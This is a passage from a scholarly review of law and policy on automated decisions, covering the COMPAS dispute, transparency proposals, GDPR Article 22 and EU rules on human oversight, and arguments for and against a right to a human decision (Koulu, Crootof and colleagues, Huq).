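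Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, proved that, in general, if two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool's labels cannot be equally reliable for both groups and also have the same false positive and false negative rates in each. In the Broward data, about 51 per cent of Black and 39 per cent of white defendants faced new charges. Some of that difference may reflect policing rather than conduct, because charges also depend on whom the police arrest.

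Koulu (2020), in *Human Control over Automation*, describes how algorithmic discrimination became a common topic in research, politics and the press after ProPublica's article. The affair was partly good news for people who wanted transparency, because the journalists had used public records and never saw Northpointe's code. Outsiders could evidently gather evidence of bias while the formula stayed secret. But the evidence did not settle what the tool's owners should do, because somebody still had to decide which kind of error mattered more. Washington (2017), in *How to Argue with an Algorithm*, complained that legal scholars had neglected how lawyers should frame such debates in court.

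### The limits of disclosure

Northpointe chose secrecy for commercial reasons, and governments can respond as customers. Citron had already suggested making open code a condition of public funding. Wexler (2018), in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets*, argued that companies should have no special privilege to withhold trade secrets from criminal defendants, since a judge can order the defence's experts to keep what they see confidential. Some developers also fear that people will game a published formula. This worry is more serious for a tool that relies on what defendants say in an interview than for a bail tool that counts missed hearings, where defendants would improve their scores mostly by attending their hearings.

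Some models are hard to explain even when nothing about them is secret. A machine-learning system may combine thousands of features in ways that don't correspond to any reason a person would give. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020) summarises a long-running disagreement about this. Many researchers see a trade-off between a system's accuracy and how well people can understand it, while others think engineers can often avoid the trade-off by designing simpler models.

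In the COMPAS case, Justice Abrahamson cited some evidence for the optimists, a study in which a model that used only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests performed as well as COMPAS. Where only a complex model will do, engineers can build a simpler model that imitates it and explain the simpler one. But the simpler model may fail to match the complex one in the case somebody is asking about. The reasons drawn from it are then not the ones that produced the output, as with a machine judge that picks the result first.

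Other critics argued that people can rarely act on what they learn. Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, warned of a "transparency fallacy". Most individuals lack the time, money and expertise to turn an explanation into a successful challenge, so a right to explanation may make them feel they have a remedy when they don't. Edwards and Veale put more hope in duties on the organisations that build and run the systems, such as assessing the likely impact on people in advance. Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without Knowing*, listed ten limits of transparency, among them that seeing inside a system is different from understanding it, and that disclosure achieves little if nobody has the power to act on it. The Wisconsin court acknowledged that the state had not validated COMPAS on its own population, but still upheld Loomis's sentence.

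Defenders of transparency could answer that this is a reason to disclose more useful information. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2018), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have had to be different for them to get another result. The burglary defendant might learn that he would have been in the medium band with one fewer missed hearing. His lawyer could then see, without training in statistics, that the hospital record is worth finding. Woodruff and colleagues place such explanations alongside efforts to let people challenge decisions and correct faulty data. This approach helps a defendant whose file contains an error much more than one whose file is accurate but who objects to the weights.

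Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, questioned whether disclosure was the right aim. Published source code doesn't show whether the agency actually ran that version. They proposed using cryptography instead. Before deciding any cases, the agency publishes a commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope containing the decision rule, so that it can't later change the rule unnoticed. With each decision it provides a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the result follows from the committed rule and the person's data, without revealing the rule or anyone's data to the public. A court could still order the agency to disclose the rule.

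A proof of this kind would have assured Loomis that Northpointe had scored him by the same formula as everybody else, which he had never disputed. He wanted to know whether the formula was any good, and a company can apply a bad formula consistently. Kroll and colleagues' method can also prove other properties, such as that a rule meets a chosen standard of fairness, but somebody must specify the standard beforehand, and ProPublica and Northpointe would have specified different ones. The method covers only the software, so it could show that COMPAS had calculated Loomis's score correctly, but not how much that score had contributed to his six years in prison.

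## How human oversight became the main safeguard, 2018 to 2021

A legislature can respond to a secret algorithm by requiring its disclosure, limiting what a decision maker may rely on, or requiring that a human decide. European lawmakers had tried the last two long before the dispute over COMPAS. Between 2018 and 2021, human oversight became central to the EU's plans for regulating AI.

### The French rule and the 1995 directive

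With its law of 6 January 1978, France became one of the first European states to have a general data protection law, as a government bill published by the Assemblée nationale (2001) later noted. The law's final text, in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), restricts courts more than administrative and private decision makers. A court decision that involves judging someone's behaviour may not be based on automated processing that yields a profile of the person or his personality. An administrative or private decision of the same kind may not be based *solely* on such processing.

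On a natural reading, a French judge could not base her decision to detain the burglary defendant even partly on a risk score. An official deciding whether he was reliable enough for a taxi licence could use a score, but not as her only basis. Neither rule applied to a computer calculating a pension, because that doesn't involve judging anyone's behaviour.

The same law gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing when the results were used against them. Loomis wanted much the same thing four decades later. The French right applied whether or not a human had made the final decision.

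The EU's data protection directive of 1995 followed the weaker of the two French rules. Its Article 15, quoted in *The Ironies of Automation Law* (Jones, 2015), gave every person the right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". The right covered decisions that had legal or other significant effects and were based on processing that evaluated something personal, such as creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. Article 15 had no stricter rule for courts, but French legislators were reluctant to give theirs up. When parliament revised the law in 2018, the National Assembly's law committee adopted *Amendement n° CL104* (Forteza, 2018), which kept the separate bar for court decisions.

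### Article 22, clause by clause

In May 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation replaced the directive, and its Article 22 took over from Article 15. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), which this EU advisory body revised in February 2018, interpret the article in detail. (A separate directive with similar provisions covers the police and criminal justice, so benefit claims are a better illustration here than bail.)

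The first paragraph gives people "the right not to be subject to" certain decisions. This could mean that a person has to object, or that organisations must not make such decisions even if nobody objects. According to De Cooman, legal scholars have debated the question. The Article 29 Working Party preferred the second reading, under which the article protects people automatically. If people had to object, the article would do little for a claimant who never learns that software rejected her claim.

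The rule applies only to decisions "based solely on automated processing". Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid the rule by having someone click "confirm". If an employee routinely applies the computer's profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. Human involvement must be meaningful, which requires a person with "the authority and competence to change the decision" who considers all the relevant data.

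Suppose a benefits office has software that proposes refusals. A temporary worker who is only allowed to forward them lacks authority. An experienced official may have the authority and the competence, but if her screen shows only a total income, she can't discover that the software has miscounted an insurance payment. It is harder to classify an official who has the full file and the power to change the result but almost never uses either. Under the guidelines, organisations should record the degree of human involvement when they assess a system's risks, but this record describes the planned procedure, which an official may not follow when busy.

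Article 22 covers automated decisions "including profiling", meaning the automated evaluation of personal aspects such as someone's health, reliability or performance at work. The Working Party took these words to mean that a decision can fall under the article without any profiling. It gave the example of a speeding fine, which need not involve profiling if it is based purely on a camera's evidence, but does if the amount also depends on the driver's habits over time. The French law and the 1995 directive had dealt only with evaluations of the person.

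The decision must also have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. Most legal decisions easily meet this condition. Examples in the guidelines include denying someone housing benefit, admission to a country or citizenship, and private decisions such as refusing someone credit or a job.

The second paragraph allows an organisation to make solely automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. The exception for decisions authorised by law matters most for public authorities, because a legislature that wants automated benefit refusals can pass a statute allowing them. Koulu concludes that these broad exceptions make the ban much narrower than the first paragraph suggests.

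Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the third paragraph gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. The Working Party expected the same minimum from statutes that authorise automated decisions. Here too, the reviewer must be able to change the result, and should thoroughly assess all the data, including anything new the person supplies. A fourth paragraph sets stricter conditions for sensitive data, such as health data.

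Article 22 doesn't apply if an official decides the claim. If the software decides it under an exception, an official may have to review the result afterwards. According to the guidelines, an organisation with no exception to rely on can increase human intervention until its process is no longer fully automated.

The duty to give people meaningful information about a system's logic applies only to solely automated decisions. For other decisions, the Working Party called providing this information good practice, although organisations must still tell people enough to make the processing fair. Oddly, a claimant may therefore be entitled to learn less about the software when an official signs the refusal than when nobody does. This is reasonable if the official has reached her own view and can explain it, but if she has simply followed the software, the claimant loses an explanation of the decision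 merely because she signed it.

### From ethical guidelines to a proposed law

Article 22 covers decisions in which no human takes a real part. The AI policies that European institutions drafted from 2018 onwards called for human oversight even when a system only advises.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, issued an ethical charter on AI in judicial systems in December 2018. One of its five principles includes transparency, and another, "under user control", means among other things that a judge need not be bound by a system's result. Koulu says the charter even suggests a right to a "natural judge", and connects the phrase with natural persons, the legal term for human beings. But the phrase is weak evidence for a right to a human judge, because in continental law a natural judge is usually the court that the law has designated in advance, so that a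 government can't choose a friendlier one for a particular case.

In the EU, the European Commission published a strategy for AI in spring 2018 and appointed an independent group of experts, who completed their *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. They set out seven requirements, beginning with human agency and oversight. Koulu quotes their three models at length:

- "Human-in-the-loop" means that a human can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. The experts thought this was often neither possible nor desirable.
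- "Human-on-the-loop" means that a human can intervene while the system is being designed, and monitors it in operation.
- "Human-in-command" means that a human oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its effects on society, and decides when and how to use it.

Under the third model, a court could decide not to buy a bail tool, or to use one only for minor charges. The judge at the hearing usually has no part in that decision. The experts also wrote that the less oversight a human can exercise, the more testing and the stricter governance a system needs. Their checklist for practitioners included questions about who oversees the system, when and with what tools that person can intervene, and whether there is a stop button.

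The guidelines were voluntary. That same month, the Commission copied their passage on oversight almost word for word into a policy statement. In its White Paper of February 2020, it proposed mandatory requirements for high-risk systems and gave the examples of oversight described earlier, such as allowing only a human to refuse benefits. All of these examples concern systems that somebody has already decided to use. They do not include the experts' "in command" model, which allows for the option of not using the system.

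In April 2021 the Commission proposed an AI Act. Systems that help a judge to research and interpret the facts and the law, or to apply the law to a case, would count as high-risk. Their developers would have to design them so that people could oversee them effectively. Overseers should be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They should also remain aware of automation bias, which is much harder for a developer to build into a product than an override.

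### What Koulu found in the policy documents

For *Human Control over Automation*, Koulu analysed the 2018 strategy, the experts' guidelines and the Commission's 2019 statement before the White Paper appeared. She used the political scientist Carol Bacchi's method, which starts from a proposed solution and works backwards to the problem it implies. For example, a city that installs more street lamps to reduce crime is treating darkness as the problem, even if the mayor's speeches are about poverty. Koulu asked what problem human oversight was supposed to solve, what the drafters took for granted, and what they left out.

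She found that they presented AI mainly as a threat to human autonomy. They described AI systems as acting, learning and sometimes manipulating, but rarely mentioned the companies that develop these systems or the authorities that buy them. Adding a human overseer looks like an obvious remedy if the technology is the source of danger, but it leaves the cause in place if the danger comes from an agency that bought an untested tool to save money.

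Koulu also found an old assumption, that one can divide the work cleanly between human and machine and put the human in charge. She traces it to a list that the psychologist Paul Fitts published in 1951 for air traffic control. Fitts assigned speed, computation and repetition to machines, and judgment and improvisation to humans. Later research found problems with this division. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave the operator with the hard parts and with monitoring the machine, which people do badly. According to Koulu, the EU drafters took no account of this research and did not discuss whether overseers could do their job, when they should intervene, or what expertise they needed.

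She overstates her criticism when she writes that the experts' proposal implies that ethical AI needs only human control. The experts listed six other requirements and asked for more testing where oversight is weak. She also acknowledges that she took oversight to mean mainly the work of operators, whereas the "in command" model includes the people who decide whether to use a system. Her point that the drafters gave overseers no instructions is more convincing.

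Koulu gives several reasons why oversight appealed to lawmakers despite the discouraging research. She infers them from the documents and from legal theory, since she did not interview the drafters. Oversight is fairly easy to put into practice, because a legislature can create a right to it and engineers can build a screen where someone exercises it. It also fits existing procedure because, as Koulu points out in her second article on the subject, legal institutions already run on decisions by human officials, so requiring an official's involvement changes little. Finally, oversight is easy to verify, because the computer logs that somebody pressed the button or ticked the box.

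Human oversight was easier to require than alternatives such as disclosure, which trade secrets and complex models made hard to achieve. A court can require oversight and still leave the formula secret, as the Wisconsin court did in Loomis's case. Koulu adds that requiring oversight spares politicians a difficult debate about who gains power when a public authority automates its work.

She also suspects a deeper reason, which is that lawyers think of a decision as a person's act, even when an organisation produced it, and a human overseer lets them keep that view. Oversight could then make a decision seem legitimate even if the overseer never corrects anything.

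Koulu's main warning is therefore that human oversight may become "an empty procedural shell", which justifies the use of algorithms without protecting anybody's rights. Part of the danger is that human involvement is easy to verify. In the benefits office, the log might show that an official opened a file at 10.02 and confirmed the refusal at 10.03. An auditor can tell from this that a human was involved, but not whether she noticed the insurance payment. An office that knows auditors check the log has more reason to keep it complete than to give her ten minutes per file. Koulu also expects human oversight to be harder to criticise once it is law, since lawyers will then argue about how to apply the requirement and take its usefulness for granted.

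### Jones on adding and removing humans

Koulu's argument builds on a complaint Jones made five years earlier. Jones argued that when automation causes a problem, lawmakers tend to respond by "simply inserting or removing a human from the loop", and that this backfires. She based this on five cases, four of them American.

In 1893 Congress ordered railways to fit automatic couplers to freight cars to reduce deaths and injuries among workers. In 1894 one railway employee in 428 died at work and one in 33 was injured. After the railways complied, one in 357 died and one in 19 was injured. Jones blames Congress for automating a task without considering how workers would interact with the new equipment. Casualties fell only after the companies introduced broader safety programmes. However, her figures cover all causes, so they can't show that the couplers made the work more dangerous. Busier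 lines or better reporting of injuries could also have raised the rates.

Traffic cameras that replaced police officers reduced the number of drivers who ran red lights, but Jones cites evidence that some junctions became more dangerous because drivers braked harder and were hit from behind. American courts had tended to hold that no search takes place until a human sees the information, and she thinks this encouraged the government to collect data in bulk by machine. Telephone rules required a person to dial when a political campaign called a mobile phone without the owner's consent. Jones objects that people dislike unwanted calls whether a person or a machine makes them.

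Jones's fifth case is Article 15. She argues that a right to a human did little against error or bias, since humans also make errors and have biases. It could even undo one benefit of automation, that everyone goes through the same process. Suppose two claimants are wrongly refused in the same way. One has a lawyer in the family, asks for a human and gets her money, while the other accepts the refusal. Jones worried that such exceptions would go to the people officials had always favoured.

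The Working Party's reading of Article 22 as a prohibition answers part of this objection, because people don't have to invoke a prohibition to be protected by it. The objection still applies where an exception permits an automated decision, because the person then has to invoke the right to human intervention. Jones gives no figures on how Article 15 worked in practice, and concedes that her five cases may not represent a general trend. The cases do show that adding or removing a person can have effects that lawmakers did not expect, which is a reason to study the whole arrangement before changing it. Her proposals include risk assessment, tests for discrimination, transparency, and a comparison of ways to divide the work between people and machines.

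### Did oversight displace transparency?

Lawmakers and scholars were already concerned with both transparency and the human role in decisions well before 2018, so the dates don't support a simple shift from the first to the second. A 1978 French law included both a rule about the basis of decisions and a right to know the reasoning. The EU's rule against solely automated decisions is older than most of the American literature on secret algorithms. In 2008, Citron asked for both audit trails and better-trained hearing officers.

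Transparency remained a goal after 2018. The Commission's strategy called for research into explainable AI. The experts included transparency among their seven requirements, and although they listed oversight first, they described all seven as equally important. The 2021 proposal had an article on transparency next to the one on oversight, and provided for a public database of high-risk systems. The earlier demands for disclosure came largely from American law professors and defence lawyers, while the later plans for oversight came largely from European officials and their advisers. Comparing the two can therefore make it look as if the same people had changed their minds.

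The evidence suggests that emphasis shifted towards human oversight, which went from a condition in data protection law to a general requirement for high-risk AI, with models, checklists and an article of its own. Transparency increasingly served as a means to oversight. The Article 29 Working Party had argued that people affected by a decision need information about it because they can challenge it only if they understand how it was made. Under the 2021 proposal, developers owed information mainly to the organisations using their systems, so that staff could interpret the output, and the person affected had no right to an explanation of the decision.

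## What human judgement is valued for

By 2021, European policymakers had made human oversight central to their plans for AI, but they had written little about what the overseer would contribute. Legal scholars and philosophers gave reasons for involving a human, mostly between 2016 and 2024. Some of these reasons assume that a human will catch mistakes or reach fairer results, while others would hold even if human involvement never improved a decision.

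If engineers built a bail tool whose decisions were as good as those of the best judge in the state, a court that kept judges only to catch mistakes would no longer need them. A court would still need judges, however, if it owes the defendant something besides the right result, such as a hearing before another person. Error rates showing that human review fails to catch mistakes don't settle whether the defendant deserves that hearing.

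### Reasons that depend on better outcomes

Koulu thinks discretion matters most in exceptional cases, where the standard routine doesn't fit. For example, a claimant might report her income a month late because she has fled a violent partner and left her papers behind. The rule stops her benefit, and the form has no box for explaining why she was late, but an official with discretion can restart the payments. Decisions like this can also change the law, since many precedents began when a judge treated an unusual case differently.

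Koulu also takes up the philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy's suggestion that some of the apparent inefficiency of court procedure is useful. Pauses and repetitions give a judge time to think. A system that fills every pause with a recommendation may save time but make the decision worse.

However, Koulu warns against comparing automation with an imaginary official who had complete freedom. Statutes, internal guidelines and office habits bound officials long before computers did, and many routine decisions need no discretion at all. Automation often moves the remaining choices to the people who design the system. They decide in advance that a late report stops the benefit, without ever hearing about the violent partner.

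Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that machines decide differently from humans, so it is a mistake to think of them as humans without the bias. They worry mainly that automation favours whatever is easy to count. Their example is college admissions, where the most consistent policy would look only at grades and test scores, but a college may also want students with unusual experiences and a mixture of interests in each year's class. The college wants consistency with some exceptions, and Solove and Matsumi think machines are bad at applying such a policy.

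Solove and Matsumi also fear that people will argue about whether a sentencing tool predicts reoffending accurately and forget to ask how much the prediction should affect the sentence. They defend emotion too, following the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who holds that emotions involve an awareness of what is valuable. A judge's sympathy for a man who missed court because he was in hospital may make her see that the missed hearing shouldn't count against him.

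One argument for human judgement is that its inconsistency can limit the reach of prejudice. A prejudiced judge affects only the cases in her own courtroom, and perhaps not all of those, while a prejudiced system can treat everyone in the state the same way. The defendants she treats unfairly are still harmed, however. Consistent bias is also easier to detect and correct, so the comparison depends on whether anyone is checking for it.

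The argument about counting applies much better to a risk score with a fixed list of features than to a language model, which can read a letter from the hospital. Solove and Matsumi would reply that a machine can imitate what a sympathetic person writes without feeling anything. That may be true, but Volokh would again answer that litigants need a compassionate judgment and don't need the judge to feel compassion.

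In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*, Binns (2022) uses "individual justice" to mean that a decision maker should assess each case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases. A tool that also counted the burglary defendant's age, new job and hospital stay would compare him with a smaller group, but it would still predict his conduct from other people's. Binns argues that only human judgement can properly serve individual justice.

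He also recognises that it can conflict with other kinds of justice, particularly consistency. Two men with identical records might get different results in the same courthouse because their judges saw different merits in them. If individual assessment is valuable because it lets a judge consider the hospital stay, then its value depends on outcomes, and a better tool might take the stay into account too. But a better tool would not change the state's obligation if everyone is owed such an assessment regardless of the result.

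### Reasons that hold even if outcomes are no better

Koulu argues that people who go to court exercise their right to be heard by meeting with the judge. The judge's written reasons then show the parties, especially the loser, that she considered what they told her. Suppose the burglary defendant explains his hospital stay, answers the judge's question about it, and still goes to jail. A machine might have sent him there too, but he would not have had the chance to put his case to a person with the power to decide it.

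The argument applies only to decisions in which the person affected meets the decision maker, and many decisions involve no such meeting. Koulu accepts that the encounter isn't always important and that courts can partly simulate it. She also cites the Dutch judge Dory Reiling, who observes that most civil cases go through a written procedure. A man who applies for housing benefit by post never meets the official who decides, so automating the decision wouldn't deprive him of a meeting.

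In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) expected the argument that humans can spot errors to weaken as machines improved, so they looked for a more lasting reason to value human judgement and found it in democratic equality. People who judge others should themselves be open to judgement, so that the two sides could in principle change places. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror deciding whether a shopkeeper used too much force against an intruder knows that she could one day be the accused, with someone like the shopkeeper on the jury. They suggest that the legal system will not be ready for robot jurors until it has robot defendants, because a machine has no liberty to lose.

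Their argument doesn't depend on jurors being accurate, so it is hard to refute with statistics. But it is weaker outside the jury. An official who decides asylum claims will almost certainly never have to apply for asylum, and a well-paid judge is unlikely to be tried for burglary. The law still applies to the judge, which preserves equality in principle, but she probably feels much less than a juror does that she could be the next defendant.

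In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher (2016) addresses the legitimacy of public decisions more generally. He adapts an older worry about government by experts, that even if experts know best, other people may reasonably refuse to be ruled by those whose superior knowledge they can't check. For example, a child protection agency might use a system that predicts danger better than its social workers do, in ways that neither they nor the parents can follow. Children may be safer, but the people affected can no longer take much part in the decision. Danaher considers both resisting such systems and accommodating them, and expects neither to succeed without giving up other things we value.

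If he is right, putting a human in the loop is not enough. The social worker formally takes part when she approves the output, but she can't discuss it with the parents if she doesn't understand it. Koulu similarly distinguishes participation by the decision maker from participation by the person affected. Human oversight directly provides only the first, and the overseer then has to make sure the parents can take part too.

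The remaining reasons concern explanation and responsibility. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, point out that someone who loses a job or is refused parole needs reasons to decide whether to accept the decision or contest it. Reasons can help correct mistakes, but their value may not depend only on outcomes. A prisoner may deserve an explanation even when parole was rightly refused and he has no prospect of changing the result. Unless the human decision maker understands why the system made its recommendation, her explanation is invented afterwards.

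Similarly, it is fair to hold a decision maker responsible for a decision if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make it. If she lacks them, the claimant can still blame her because she signed the decision, but other people may have determined the result.

Many of these reasons concern human dignity, and Crootof and colleagues distinguish two versions of the dignity claim. On the strong version, the presence of a human is itself a mark of respect. On the weaker version, the human matters because of what she does, such as considering a person's circumstances or letting that person contest the decision. A machine could in principle do those things too. The strong version avoids this problem, but its defenders have to explain why a tired official who spends thirty seconds on a file shows more respect than a careful machine.

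### Nine roles for the human

Crootof and colleagues share Koulu's complaint that lawmakers rarely specify what the human is for. They distinguish nine roles, including some that few lawmakers would admit to having in mind:

- Corrective: she catches errors, adjusts the result to unusual circumstances or counteracts bias.
- Resilience: she takes over, or stops the system, when it fails.
- Justificatory: she gives reasons that make the decision more acceptable.
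- Dignitary: she protects the dignity of the person whom the decision affects.
- Accountability: she is someone to hold liable or to blame.
- Stand-in: she is proof that somebody has done something about the risks of automation.
- Friction: she slows the system down.
- Warm body: she keeps a job that automation would otherwise remove.
- Interface: she helps people use the system, for example by entering their data or explaining its output.

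The roles require different powers. An official who corrects errors must be able to change the result. One who explains decisions needs to understand the system, but could explain them without the power to change them. An official whose only function is to take the blame needs neither, and giving her real authority might even work against the people she protects. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. The official instead protects the technology, at her own expense.

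Suppose a benefits office gives one official all of these jobs. To correct errors, she should look for reasons to doubt a proposed refusal, but those doubts make it harder to defend the refusal when she explains it to the claimant. She should adjust the result to each claimant's circumstances, but if she does so too freely, the office loses the equal treatment that was one reason for buying the software. Careful checking also adds useful friction, but too much delay can leave claimants without money for rent.

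Some conflicts involve the official's own interests. Her union may want to keep her post even if better software would make fewer mistakes without her. According to Crootof and colleagues, people often defend such posts as a way of correcting errors, which makes it harder to discuss improving the software instead. They want people who support protecting jobs to be open about it, though they don't condemn that aim. In their medical example, a rule that protects doctors' jobs could leave more patients injured.

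An official who mainly serves as an interface can also fail in the dignitary role. Crootof and colleagues describe a clerk at a motor vehicle office who answers every complaint by explaining that the computer won't let her do anything else. The customer has dealt with a person but may well feel more like a number than before. They therefore want lawmakers to state which roles they intend, so that an agency can give the official the right powers and others can check whether she succeeds. The roles would still conflict, but somebody would have to decide openly which comes first.

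### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Even a good reason for involving humans may not justify giving each person a right to a human decision. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) examines the possible grounds for such a right and finds them all too weak. Huq considers only decisions that governments make in large numbers and with plenty of past data, such as those on welfare, bail and parts of sentencing. He argues that the right must mean human involvement after the machine has classified somebody, because humans choose the data and design of every system and every machine decision would otherwise already satisfy it.

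Accuracy is the most obvious reason to value human judgement, but Huq thinks machines often make fewer errors than humans on the predictive tasks they can do. He observes that American courts don't promise everyone a correct decision, only a process that keeps the error rate acceptably low over many cases. He is troubled by errors that fall more heavily on a disadvantaged group, but human decision makers can distribute errors just as unfairly, and may make more of them.

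Huq also doubts that participation is valuable for its own sake. Criminal defendants usually take part through lawyers, and even those who represent themselves must follow rules they may not understand. Facing a human can also be humiliating, because a powerful stranger discusses a person's failings and may dislike him. Some people might find more dignity in an impersonal machine. Huq suspects that the wish for a human is partly a matter of taste, which the next generation may not share. A defendant may hope for mercy, but nobody is entitled to it, so it is a poor basis for a right.

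The strongest argument for a right to a human decision is that some information can come only from the affected person. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose story was told by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Taylor was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. It seems hard to object to giving everyone in her position a right to that kind of review.

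Huq replies that we have to count everyone who would use the right. People who were correctly refused will appeal too, and the reviewer can't always tell them from people who were wrongly refused, like Catherine Taylor. Those with more money or education may also be more likely to appeal. Suppose a housing office's system refuses 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly. Thirty of the wrongly refused claimants appeal, along with 100 who were correctly refused, and the reviewer decides 80 per cent of each group's appeals correctly. She grants 24 rightful claims and 20 that she should have refused, so total errors fall from 50 to 46. If 150 correctly refused claimants appeal instead of 100, she wrongly grants 30 claims and total errors rise to 56.

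He has two further answers to Taylor's case. Where the law lists exactly which facts matter, an unexpected fact may be irrelevant however sympathetic it is. And if the system often lacks a fact that does matter, the agency should add it to the data for everybody. Helping only those who appeal might reduce the pressure to add it.

Huq supports this with the history of American federal sentencing guidelines, which he regards as a very simple algorithm. In 2005 the Supreme Court made them advisory, which gave judges more freedom to depart from them. Differences between judges then grew sharply, nearly doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities also grew. He also cites research in which probation officers' overrides made predictions less accurate. The sentencing history shows that discretion can produce inconsistency, but it doesn't show which judge gave the better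 sentence. Huq concedes that a disparity alone doesn't prove an arrangement is flawed.

Other arguments for human decisions concern how the state ought to act. One is that the state must have reasons for what it does. Huq answers that it often acts without giving any, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. A machine's decision does have reasons, which its designers supplied earlier. Another argument is that the state must treat people as individuals. Huq answers that human judgement relies on generalisations too, and that designers can give a machine facts about each person.

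Huq takes a narrower version of this last objection more seriously. If nine out of ten people at a concert got in without paying and a court fined everyone there, nobody would have a reason to buy a ticket next time, because a ticket wouldn't prevent the fine. Group statistics are therefore a bad basis for punishing past conduct if the aim is deterrence. But he points out that governments mostly use machine learning to predict, and that deterrence is the state's interest rather than the defendant's.

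Finally, he considers whether human decisions benefit society by making state power slower and more expensive to use. He allows that this might justify keeping humans involved in lethal drone strikes. But this argument is a poor basis for an individual right, since the benefit to society would depend on who happened to invoke the right.

Huq instead proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. Statisticians call a tool calibrated if, for example, about 30 in every 100 people it rates at a 30 per cent risk of missing court do miss it. Huq's right seems broader, since he also intends it to deal with due process, privacy and discrimination. He prefers audits, tests of the code and better training data to reviewing cases one by one. In his view, the important question about Taylor's refusal is whether a flawed system produced it, and a single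 mistake doesn't prove that it did.

### Replies to Huq

The totals in the housing example count a wrongful refusal and a wrongful grant as equally bad. If we think refusing an eligible family is twice as bad as granting help wrongly, the 50 original errors weigh 100. With 150 undeserving appeals, the 26 remaining refusals and 30 wrongful grants weigh 82, so the review is worthwhile after all. Huq points out, however, that money paid to the wrong person might have gone to someone in need. His argument shows that human review has real drawbacks, but how much they matter depends on a value judgement.

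Solove and Matsumi raise a related problem with accuracy. There can be a correct answer to whether someone committed a burglary, but the proper length of his sentence depends on what punishment is for. A prediction of whether he will reoffend is also less reliable than it looks, because that depends partly on the sentence, including what happens to him in prison and whether anyone employs him afterwards. Here they are closer to Huq than one might expect, and they quote his view that machines are not yet suitable for decisions with ethical components. For bail, Huq could let legislators make the ethical choice by setting the level of risk that justifies detention, but then nobody would make that choice with the particular defendant in mind.

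Michigan's experience suggests that human review can reduce errors considerably. According to Crootof and colleagues, the state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to look for fraud. It flagged people and sent questionnaires to electronic mailboxes that many of them no longer checked. If someone didn't answer, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93 per cent of the system's fraud findings were wrong. When a human reviewer took part, the figure was 44 per cent. The cases may have differed in other ways, and 44 per cent is still appalling, but the figures are evidence against assuming that human review generally makes things worse.

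Huq could fairly answer that Michigan needed a better system in the long run, but people who were losing part of their wages needed someone to stop the deductions that week. An agency can also learn from individual complaints that its system is broken. Huq accepts that complaints might have this use, and Citron had already argued that a fault found in one person's case could lead to corrections in thousands of others.

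Huq finds it harder to dismiss the reasons that don't depend on outcomes. In a footnote, he discusses the legal theorist T.R.S. Allan's claim that the law can demand citizens' allegiance only if they take part as morally responsible equals. Huq is not persuaded, but admits he may have no complete response. Danaher's worry about legitimacy is similar, and the argument that judges should be able to change places with defendants also doesn't depend on error rates. Crootof and colleagues suggest that dignity and the need for justification might be enough to keep judges at the centre of sentencing, even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better than they did.

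None of this establishes a right as broad as the one Huq attacks. A legislature could require human judges in criminal sentencing and let software decide parking permits. It would need to explain why sentencing is different, but it would not have to hold that every machine decision wrongs someone.

### What people prefer and what protects them

Several researchers have asked whether people find human involvement fairer. Some of the best evidence about being heard predates the debate about AI. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) gave students a task with a work target. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, when it could no longer make a difference, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those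 who never spoke.

This supports Koulu's point, drawn from Lind's work with the psychologist Tom Tyler, that people want to speak their minds and don't necessarily need written reasons. It also shows why feeling fairly treated is poor evidence of being protected, since the students who spoke afterwards had no influence on the target. Tyler and others have argued that people who feel that officials treat them fairly are more willing to obey the law, although Huq notes that researchers have challenged the evidence for this.

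In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) ran three experiments on automated decisions such as refusing a loan. Participants read invented cases with different types of explanation and judged how just the decisions were. Some thought it unfair for an algorithm to make any important decision from past data. The type of explanation affected participants' judgements mainly when each participant saw several types. The study identifies common objections to automation, but it can't measure how much a human would help because it didn't compare the same decisions with and without one.

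For *Governing Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Martin and Waldman surveyed people using short scenarios about public decisions, varying details such as the importance of the decision, the source of the data and the part played by humans. Crootof and colleagues report that respondents found decisions less legitimate as the AI's involvement increased, but that it mattered far more whether the data had been collected for that decision or assembled by a third party. Martin and Waldman also found that putting a human in the loop made algorithmic decisions seem more legitimate, even when they were likely to contain significant errors.

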